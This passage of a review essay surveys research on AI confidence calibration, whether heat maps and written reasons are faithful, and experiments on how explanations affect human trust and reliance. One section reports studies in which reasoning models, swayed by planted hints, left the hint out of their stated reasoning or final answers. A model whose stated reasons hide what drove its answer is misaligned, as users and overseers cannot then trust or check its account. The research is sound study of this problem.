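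Other attempts to improve confidence scores under shift have had partial success. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to give one confidence score before reasoning and another after. The improvement carried over to general questions, although the scores still did not match accuracy there. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a new method had an average ECE of 0.08 on languages it had not been fitted to, compared with 0.14 for the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. But a variant that did well on familiar data did worse than those raw probabilities when the type of mathematics problem changed. Ovadia and colleagues had found the same problem with temperature scaling seven years earlier.

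The newest models also seem to misjudge their general ability. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 2026) describes a quick experiment that asked models to estimate their own scores on an index of AI capability. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates. Recent models tended to underestimate themselves, and they barely changed their estimates after getting the chance to test themselves. A user who wants to know how good a model is at a task should therefore look for test results instead of asking the model.

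### A trust score without users

Some researchers have turned confidence and correctness into a number they call trust. Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, start from the idea that we trust someone less if they are confidently wrong or hesitantly right. They define the "question-answer trust" of an answer given with confidence $C$ as

$$Q = \begin{cases} C^{\alpha} & \text{if the answer is right} \\ (1-C)^{\beta} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

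The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the formula rewards confidence in right answers and penalises it in wrong ones. Wong and colleagues set both to 1, so a right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.9 and a wrong one scores 0.1. They average the scores for each category of answer, and then average across categories to get a single number for the network, NetTrustScore. They calculated it for four well-known image classifiers on 2,500 pictures:

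| Network | Accuracy | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.713 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.739 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.776 |

ResNet-50 has the highest NetTrustScore, although it is also the most confident when it is wrong. NetTrustScore ranks the four networks in the same order as accuracy does, so here it added little information beyond accuracy.

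With both exponents at 1, the formula also rewards overconfidence. In the example with the new camera, the classifier is right on 70 of 100 images. If it keeps giving 90% confidence, its average score is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$. If its confidence drops to 70%, matching its accuracy, the average falls to $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. A confidence of 100% would raise it to 0.70. The Brier score doesn't have this flaw, since it improves from 0.25 to 0.21 when the confidence drops from 90% to 70%. Developers who use NetTrustScore to choose models could therefore pick ones that give no warning when conditions change.

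NetTrustScore measures a model, not anyone's trust in it. It is calculated from the model's answers, its confidence and the correct answers, which Wong and colleagues imagine coming from an all-knowing oracle. A user who had the correct answers would have no need to trust the model. The same classifier would get the same NetTrustScore in two clinics with similar patients, even if the doctors in one followed all its advice and the doctors in the other had switched it off. Wong and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which people thought less of partners who turned out to be overconfident, but those people had learned how their partners performed. On Lee and See's graph, NetTrustScore belongs on the axis for the system's capability, and researchers would still have to measure the user's trust separately.

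The scores for individual categories may be more useful than the overall score. All four networks did badly on "screen" and "monitor", which are hard to tell apart. A user who knew this could be careful with those two answers and still rely on the networks for teapots, where all four did well.

### Whether heat maps are faithful

A faithful explanation describes what produced the output. A heat map that highlights a mole's border is unfaithful if the classifier relied on a ruler in the photo, even if the map looks sensible to a dermatologist.

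Researchers cannot directly check a heat map against the truth, because nobody has a complete list of what a deep network used. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed an indirect test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a heat map describes what a trained network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They replaced the weights (the numbers set by training) of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. After each step, they redrew the heat maps and compared them with the originals.

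Some methods passed, including simple gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. Others produced maps that barely changed. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp, attractive pictures, still outlined the object in the photograph after the researchers had randomised the network's upper layers and it could no longer classify anything. Adebayo and colleagues noted that such maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in any image without using the network. On a photograph of a mole, a map like this would trace the border whether or not the classifier used it, and a dermatologist would probably find it persuasive because she looks at borders herself.

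A map that changes when the weights change depends on the network in some way, but it may still point to the wrong pixels. In 2021, Nishanth Arun and colleagues applied a stricter set of tests to eight heat-map methods on chest X-rays. They checked whether the maps located the disease, changed when the weights were random, and stayed similar when the researchers retrained the network. Every method failed at least one test. The location test does not strictly measure faithfulness, because a faithful map of a bad classifier may fail it. Failing to respond to random weights is much stronger evidence that a map is unfaithful.

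Another common test is to cover the highlighted pixels and check whether the model's score falls more than it does with random pixels covered. This directly tests whether the model relies on the highlighted pixels, but an image with grey patches is unlike anything in the training data. The score might fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the model has lost evidence it relied on.

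*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes a more sweeping criticism of explanations produced after the fact, either with a second, simpler model or with estimates of how much each input mattered. It argues that if such an explanation matched everything the original model computes, the original would have been understandable all along. It concludes that any explanation of a truly opaque model must be unfaithful, or at least that nobody can know how faithful it is. The paper favors having qualified experts test a model's outputs over trying to explain them, much as Shen recommends.

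Afroogh and colleagues show that no simple explanation of a complex model can be complete, but an incomplete explanation can still be right about one important thing. For example, "The score falls from 67% to 20% if you remove the ruler" leaves out nearly everything the network does, yet anyone can verify it by running the model again. Most of their objection does not apply to explanations that make checkable claims like this, but it does apply to a coloured patch with no stated consequence, because it is unclear what would prove the patch wrong.

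### Whether written reasons are faithful

Written reasons make more definite claims, and researchers can test them by adding a likely influence on the answer and checking whether the reasons mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had very probably influenced it. On average, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did so in 39%. In the other cases, the models argued for the new answer without mentioning the hint.

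Both models are old by now, and a follow-up on newer ones found a different problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) looked separately at the thinking trace, which is the working a reasoning model writes before it answers, and at the answer itself. Three of the models mentioned hints in nearly all their traces but hardly ever in their answers:

| Model | Traces that mention the hint | Answers that mention the hint |
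|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

This is much better than 25% for someone who can read the trace. But many users see only the answer, and a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to read pages of reasoning even if she can. With these three models, she would almost never have learned about the hint from the short explanation attached to the answer.

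The exact rates depend heavily on how faithful reasoning is counted. In *Lie to Me*, a language model judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a different automatic procedure gave 82.6%. The two methods differed most on hints that appealed to the tested model's tendency to agree with the user or with its own earlier answers. A difference of a few percentage points between two models in such a test therefore means little, but no plausible counting error could explain a gap between 93% and 0%.

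Researchers also disagree about whether failing to mention a hint makes reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it need not. The reasoning may describe real steps towards the answer but omit one of the influences on them, as a doctor might look at a scan more closely because of a colleague's remark and then report only what she saw. The paper also warns against assuming that a model used a hint because it mentioned one, since the model may mention the hint when checking its answer at the end even though the hint played no part in the reasoning.

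This is a fair objection to calling every omission a fabrication, but the omission is serious either way for a user who has to anticipate failures. Suppose a referral letter suggesting melanoma sways a model, which then writes two good sentences about the mole's border. The sentences may be true, but the dermatologist will not learn from them that the model tends to agree with referral letters, so she will be unprepared when a new colleague starts sending letters that are often wrong.

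The harm is greatest when the user has only the reasons to judge an answer by. If a classifier that is right on 80 of 100 lesions writes equally convincing reasons for its right and wrong answers, an answer with a convincing reason still has an 80% chance of being right. A dermatologist reassured by those reasons would trust the classifier more without justification. If the classifier instead wrote convincing reasons for 90% of its right answers and only 30% of its wrong ones, 72 of the 78 convincing answers would be right, or 92%, and she would be justified in trusting those answers more.

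If a new camera then reduced the number of right answers to 60, the number of convincing reasons would fall from 78 to 66, which could alert her. If the reasons were equally convincing for right and wrong answers, that number would not change and she would have no such warning.

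## Experiments that compare AI advice with and without explanations

A faithful explanation can fail to help a dermatologist if she ignores it or draws the wrong conclusion from it. To measure the effect of explanations, researchers give one group a model's advice and another group the same advice with explanations, then compare the groups' trust or decisions. Comparing explained advice with no advice would not isolate that effect, since most of the difference could come from the advice itself.

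The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2018 to 2024 and used models much weaker than today's. Their age matters less than it would in a test of the models, because the experiments measure how people respond to advice that is sometimes wrong.

### Confidence scores and feature explanations

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether confidence scores and explanations help people decide when to follow a model. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, guessed whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. For each case, the workers made their own guess, received information from the model and then chose between their answer and the model's. They earned 5 cents for each correct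 final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

In the first experiment, 72 people judged 40 cases each. Half of them saw the model's confidence as a frequency, for example that it was right 8 times out of 10 on similar people. The cases were split equally among five levels of confidence between 50% and 100%. People who saw the model's confidence switched to its answer much more often when that confidence was above 80%, while the others switched about equally often at every level. Showing confidence had the same effect on participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the model before seeing its answer.

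The confidence scores therefore calibrated trust, but they did not make the final answers more accurate. On their own, the participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the participants, so they did worse than the model even where its confidence was low, and knowing when to doubt it did little to improve their answers.

In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the scores with a bar chart of how much each fact pushed the prediction up or down, a form of feature attribution. People who saw the charts switched about equally often however confident the model was, as did people who saw neither charts nor scores. The charts gave a clue to the model's confidence, since the bars in the two directions nearly balance when a prediction is close, but participants would have had to add up the bars themselves.

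The second result is much weaker evidence than the first, because Zhang and colleagues compared only nine people who saw the charts with nine who saw scores and nine who saw neither. With groups this small, researchers are likely to detect an effect only if it is well over one standard deviation (a measure of how far individuals typically are from the average). *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger experiment, with about 300 people, that also found no benefit on a related measure. People who received AI advice were slightly more confident in their decisions than people who received none, but adding explanations made no detectable difference.

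Badly calibrated confidence scores can also mislead people. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people which of three cities a photograph showed. The AI that helped them was right 70% of the time, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People followed 28% of the wrong advice when the scores were accurate and 41% when they were too high. The advice improved accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the scores were accurate, 7.2 when they were too high and 6.5 when they were too low. Only about a quarter of the people given inflated scores noticed a problem with the scores.

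Classifiers tend to become overconfident under distribution shift, so a confidence score that helps a dermatologist could lead her to accept wrong advice more often after her clinic changes its camera.

### A transparent model and its large errors

Developers can use a simple model and show people how it works, instead of explaining a complicated one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this approach in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results.

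The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two features or eight, and they saw either the model's numbers as well as its predictions or only the predictions. The fifth group had no model. The researchers chose ten ordinary apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference among the first four groups came from how the model looked.

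People who saw how the two-feature model worked were best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense they understood it. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although everyone would have done better on these apartments by copying the model. They reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the predictions on a five-point scale, though this difference did not reappear in the second experiment.

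The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million. People who could see this number stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people with a black-box model did. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, they also made larger errors than the black-box groups, and people without any model made the smallest errors.

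A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same overall pattern. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, meaning that people busy with a table of numbers may overlook that the apartment is unusual. The later experiments support this explanation. People who saw the workings corrected the model better when they had estimated the prices before seeing the model, and their disadvantage nearly disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual apartments.

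The experiments used only two unusual apartments, one of them invented, so they cannot establish how often transparency has this effect. They are still some of the most relevant evidence on trustability, because an apartment unlike the others is a small example of changed conditions. A dermatologist studying a heat map could similarly fail to notice that the photograph is blurred or shows a kind of lesion she has never seen the classifier handle.

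### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

Several studies before 2020 had found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Anything that made people follow this AI more often, even empty praise for it, would have raised their accuracy.

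Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks. In two of them, workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and the AI was right 84% of the time. In the third, workers answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, and the AI was right 65% of the time. In each task, one group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer with its confidence. Further groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words in the reviews or short written arguments for answers to the logic questions.

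On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. AI advice with a confidence score raised this to 89%, better than either the people or the AI alone. Adding highlights for the AI's answer gave 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In all three tasks, no kind of explanation was significantly better than the confidence score alone, even when a person had picked the highlights or written the arguments.

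On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the average did not show. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, so a gain of one point on those reviews cancels a loss of about five points on the rest. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would miss a considerable rise in overreliance.

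The book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and participants learned after every review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on the AI less after seeing some obvious mistakes.

People also liked explanations that did not improve their accuracy. On the beer reviews, 57% of people who saw only the confidence score rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 70% of those who saw highlights chosen by a person, which covered both possible answers when the AI was unsure. The pattern was similar in the other two tasks. A company that surveyed its customers might therefore wrongly conclude that its explanations worked.

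### Empty and random explanations

In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people complied with a request more often if it came with a reason, even a nonsensical one. Malin Eiband and colleagues tested a similar idea with a nutrition recommender in 2019. Some users received real explanations of its recommendations, and others received explanations that told them nothing. Both groups reported similar trust.

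Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, also measured behaviour. They had usable answers from 286 people, who judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, first alone and then with a classifier's help. Some people saw four highlighted words per tweet that really had driven the prediction, some saw four random words, and some saw no highlights. The researchers used three classifiers. One was wrong 97% of the time, and people trusted it little whatever they saw. The results for the other two were:

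| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighted words | Stated trust (out of 5) | Right answers changed to match a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |

Highlights never raised the trust people reported, and they lowered it for the most accurate classifier. Yet people shown faithful highlights from that classifier were the most likely to follow its wrong advice. With only a questionnaire, the highlights would have seemed to make people more cautious.

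The 36% figure rests on little data, though. This classifier made at most about one mistake per set of tweets, and each group had only about 30 people, so the gap between 36% and 6% comes from the behaviour of about ten people. The 76% classifier made three or four mistakes per set, and the highlights had almost no effect on how often people followed those mistakes.

Random highlights reduced trust in the 76% classifier, whereas Eiband and colleagues' empty explanations produced as much trust as real ones. This may be because people can see that randomly chosen words make no sense, while an empty sentence reads normally. If so, a dermatologist would get no warning that a heat map is unfaithful when it neatly traces the border of a mole. Papenmeier and colleagues did not test explanations that look sensible but are false, and they recommend that others do.

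### Longer explanations from language models

Language models usually give reasons with their answers, and a developer can easily make those reasons longer or shorter. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2024) studied how the reasons and their length affect users' confidence in answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. They measured a calibration gap, which is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's internal confidence. They also measured a discrimination gap, which is how much better the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than people's confidence does.

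People tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with the models' normal explanations. Longer explanations increased their confidence, even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps between confidence and accuracy narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, so the wording caused part of the problem.

Trust that comes from an answer's length is unwarranted in Jacovi and Miller's sense, because it would stay the same if the model became less accurate but its answers stayed as long.

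### Experiments with doctors

Neurosurgeons in one experiment were only slightly more accurate when an AI's prediction came with an explanation, although they have more expertise than crowd workers to check it against. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes the experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and part of it may have come from practice or a further look at the scans, because the surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence.

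*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke et al., 2024) describes a more encouraging result from 223 doctors who read X-rays. Doctors in internal and emergency medicine made more accurate diagnoses when the AI advice came with marks on the image. Radiologists, who had less to learn from the marks, did not improve significantly. The marks had no meaningful effect on either group's confidence in their diagnoses. However, the title of the original study attributes the benefit to correct advice.

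*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, anything that makes people more likely to accept the advice also makes them more accurate, and researchers cannot tell whether people would have accepted wrong advice just as readily.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues did include bad advice in a 2023 study. They had clinicians diagnose hospital patients with help from a model that was systematically biased in some cases. The biased model made the clinicians less accurate, and explanations did not remedy this. Explanations ought to be most useful when advice is biased, because a doctor who learns that a model relies on something irrelevant has good reason to ignore it.

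### Pooled results on trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies in a meta-analysis, which makes their estimate less dependent on chance than any single study. They found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is weak by the scale in their own paper, on which weak correlations run from 0.1 to 0.3, although they call it moderate in the abstract. Differences in explainability account for less than 4% of the differences in trust ($0.19^2 \approx 0.036$).

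Atf and Lewis included only studies that reported statistics typical of surveys, such as correlations and the reliability of questionnaires. In a survey, people who already trust a system may also rate it as easier to understand, so the figure should not be read as the effect of adding an explanation. The results also varied considerably between studies, and the paper gives two different test statistics, 17.1 and 7.7, for what appears to be the same estimate. The figure is therefore less certain than its narrow margin of error, from 0.17 to 0.21, suggests.

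More importantly, the correlation concerns how much people trust a system, not whether they should, so it would be just as high if explanations raised trust only in bad models.

Results for clinicians are mixed. Rosenbacke and colleagues found ten studies, published up to March 2023, that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five and did not change in three, and in the other two it rose or fell depending on the explanation. The risk of bias was at least moderate in all ten, and some of the five positive results are weak. One is a survey of 295 Taiwanese doctors, who were more inclined to trust results they found easier to understand. Another does not clearly state how many clinicians took part.

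One of the two studies with varied results is more informative about whether the trust was justified. In that study, 41 practitioners used decision support for chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern for beer reviews.

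### Pooled results on decisions

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments in which people chose between possible answers. People with explained advice scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no advice, so the average person with explained advice did better than about 70% of those with none. Explained advice had a much smaller advantage over unexplained advice, at 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.16. The average person with explained advice did better than about 54% of those with unexplained advice, where 50% would mean no difference.

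In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, the standard deviation of accuracy was 5 or 6 percentage points. An effect of 0.09 standard deviations would be about half a percentage point, or one more right answer in 200.

Even this estimate may be too high, because the effect was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias. Haag rated this risk for each study. It can be higher, for example, when researchers do not describe how they assigned people to groups or drop many participants from the analysis. The effect was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

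The small average does not seem to come mainly from large benefits in some experiments cancelling large harms in others, because most of the variation between experiments disappeared when Haag removed five unusual results, and the average stayed at 0.10. Within an experiment, however, gains when the advice is right can cancel losses when it is wrong, and a meta-analysis of overall accuracy cannot show this.

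The small size of the effect also explains why single experiments so often fail to detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09 standard deviations, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group. Bansal and colleagues had about 100 per group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Their results rule out a large benefit from explanations but are compatible with the small one that Haag found.

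Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments to test the broader question of whether people and AI together do better than whichever of them is better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. It tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. On this evidence, a dermatologist using a classifier more accurate than she is would probably overrule it too often or in the wrong cases.

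*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update for generative AI, which produces text or images, found much the same. AI agents searched the literature and extracted results from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the better of people alone and AI alone.

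Vaccaro and colleagues found that gains over people working alone were larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation. This compares different studies, which may also have differed in their tasks and models, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Haag. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and warn against reading it causally. They also found that gains were larger when the AI was better than the people. If explanations made people follow a better AI more often, they would increase gains over people alone without helping anyone spot the AI's errors.

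None of these meta-analyses measured appropriate reliance. The nearest thing to a pooled result is a review by Raees and Papangelis of 22 papers that all measured it. They count seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no explicit effect. These counts cover everything the studies tried or examined, including second opinions and task difficulty, not only explanations. The review lists explanations based on features and on similar cases as examples of "no effect", and one type that lays out a deductive argument as an example of "positive". The counts also give small and large studies equal weight.

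### Why trust can rise while accuracy hardly changes

Atf and Lewis's correlation of 0.19 would correspond to a difference in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations if all their studies had compared two groups of equal size. That is roughly four times the effect on accuracy that Haag found. Both results can be true if explanations make people follow advice somewhat more often without helping them judge it.

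Suppose explanations make people switch to the model's answer in an additional share $s$ of the cases where they disagree with it, regardless of who is right. If the model is right in a share $a$ of all cases and people alone are right in a share $h$, their accuracy changes by

$$s \times (a - h)$$

The extra switching to the model's answer helps when only the model is right and hurts when only the person is right. The share of cases where only the model is right, minus the share where only the person is right, always equals the model's accuracy minus the person's.

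Explanations might make a dermatologist switch to her classifier's answer in an additional 10% of disagreements. If she and the classifier are each right on 80% of lesions, the extra switching doesn't change her accuracy on average, even if it reflects greater trust. If the classifier is right on 90%, her accuracy rises by one percentage point. In the task with fake hotel reviews, where the AI was 36 points more accurate than people, the same extra switching would have raised accuracy by 3.6 points. This fits Bansal and colleagues' criticism of the earlier studies and their own finding of no improvement when people and AI were equally accurate.

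The formula also shows how much a good explanation could add. Suppose the dermatologist and the classifier are each right on 80% of lesions and make their mistakes independently. Then the classifier is right and she is wrong on 16 of every 100 lesions. If explanations led her to switch to the classifier's answer in an additional 10% of those cases and no others, her accuracy would rise by 1.6 percentage points. Switching indiscriminately would not raise it at all.

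The sign of $a - h$ is what matters for a user whose conditions may change. If a new camera reduced the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 70%, the explanations that had raised the dermatologist's accuracy by one point would lower it by one point.

This account is a simplification, and the pooled figures for trust and accuracy come from different sets of studies. Greater trust also doesn't always lead people to switch to the AI's advice. People who saw how the simple apartment model worked reported more confidence in it but did not follow it more closely. In such cases, explanations affect decisions even less than the formula suggests.

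### Short tasks, older models and few measures of calibration

Like most research on appropriate reliance, these experiments mainly used novices with little at stake. Bansal and colleagues' participants spent about 17 seconds on each review and 13 minutes on the whole experiment. They earned 5 cents for each right answer, plus 50 cents for getting more than 90% right or a dollar for more than 95%. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowd workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. This is a reason to expect different results in a clinic, but it doesn't show whether explanations in particular would help more there. The neurosurgeons' results suggest that expertise alone is not enough.

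The short sessions also give participants little time to learn. A dermatologist who uses the same heat maps every day might notice after some months that they look scattered when the classifier is wrong, but a crowd worker couldn't be expected to notice this in 15 minutes.

The explanations were mostly bar charts, highlighted words and heat maps. Users of current language models can ask follow-up questions, request the case against an answer or have the model check a particular detail. The pooled estimate of 0.09 is weak evidence about explanations of that kind. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that fluent text can itself create unwarranted confidence.

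Few of the studies measured whether people's trust matched the model's performance. Haag had to restrict the meta-analysis to accuracy and listed trust calibration among the omitted outcomes. Researchers could often measure it without running new experiments, by reporting separately how many people followed the advice when it was right and when it was wrong.

In the main experiments, the model also stayed the same throughout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came closest to changing conditions with their two unusual apartments. They always showed these last so that people would not lose trust in the model earlier, which meant participants had no chance to adjust after seeing the model fail.

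## Experiments on what makes explanations calibrate trust

On average, explanations add very little to the accuracy of people's decisions. Some experiments had better results, though, and suggest when explanations might make trust follow a model's performance. In the best-known one, from *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to answer "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light background at the bottom.

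The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students. Eight were right, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted it to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, the paper's new method for picking out the parts of a picture that counted most towards the answer.

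| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Trust fell because of a real fault, which is what Jacovi and Miller mean by warranted distrust. But no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and hearing the same questions again may have made the students suspicious. The students had also all taken a graduate course in machine learning. The experiment tested only a bad classifier, so it cannot show whether explanations would also have lowered trust in a good one.

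Another experiment in the paper did include a better model. Two classifiers sorted online posts into atheism and Christianity. One had learned from the raw posts, where words such as "Posting" and "Host" happened to be associated with one category. The researchers had removed many such words from the better classifier's training data.

| Training data | Accuracy on posts from the same collection | Accuracy on new websites |
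|---|---|---|
| Raw posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

In one experiment, crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning compared two classifiers using up to six important words for each of six posts. They were good at picking the one that would do better on new websites, although the ordinary test score favored the other. This is some of the most direct evidence that explanations can help people anticipate distribution shift. However, the workers had an easier job than most users because they could compare two models, whereas a hospital often has one classifier and has to decide whether the explanations for its predictions are good enough.

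### False cues that users do not suspect

Most people can easily see snow in a picture and know that it isn't part of a wolf. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined what happens when users don't know what to look for. The researchers planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in training images as a false cue. In one set of hand X-rays, all the images of children before puberty carried the tag. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of them to the category paired with that cue in training.

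They then scored heat maps for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0.5 to 0.7 means moderately similar. For the faulty hand X-ray model, four heat-map methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so the maps could have supported a user's suspicion that the model relied on the tag. But the same methods scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for a sound model that ignored the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it. Guided backpropagation, the method that had kept outlining objects after researchers randomised a network's upper layers, scored highest for both models. None of the methods reliably revealed a model's dependence on blur.

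A user who doesn't suspect the tag may only look at images without it, where heat maps can't highlight it. On such images, three of the four methods produced rather different maps for the sound and faulty hand X-ray models. The researchers could see this because they had both models, but a user with only one wouldn't know what its maps should look like.

Adebayo and colleagues also had 200 people rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible false cues. The median ratings were:

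| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how much a model's answers depend on something the user specifies, such as stripes. They were the only explanation that led people to reject the faulty model, and only when people already knew about the possible cues. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations is effective for finding a cue the user doesn't suspect.

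That conclusion slightly underrates heat maps. Without a warning, people who saw them rated the sound model 4 and the faulty one 3, while people with no explanation rated both 4. The drop is in the right direction, but a rating of 3 might not stop a hospital from buying the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disagrees with the conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown false cues. It proposes a way to measure how much information explanations carry about such cues, but this doesn't show whether users would notice that information.

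A dermatologist who has read that models can rely on rulers in photographs of moles can check whether a heat map highlights the rulers. If her new camera instead gives every image a slight yellow tint, the heat map has no particular region to highlight, because the tint covers the whole image.

### Making users think before they accept advice

An explanation can't help someone who doesn't think about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features that make people think while deciding. In one version, users had to answer before they saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in a third, they had to click to see it.

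The researchers analysed answers from 199 crowd workers, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Everyone who received its advice also received an explanation, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. The results for picking the ingredient were:

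| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
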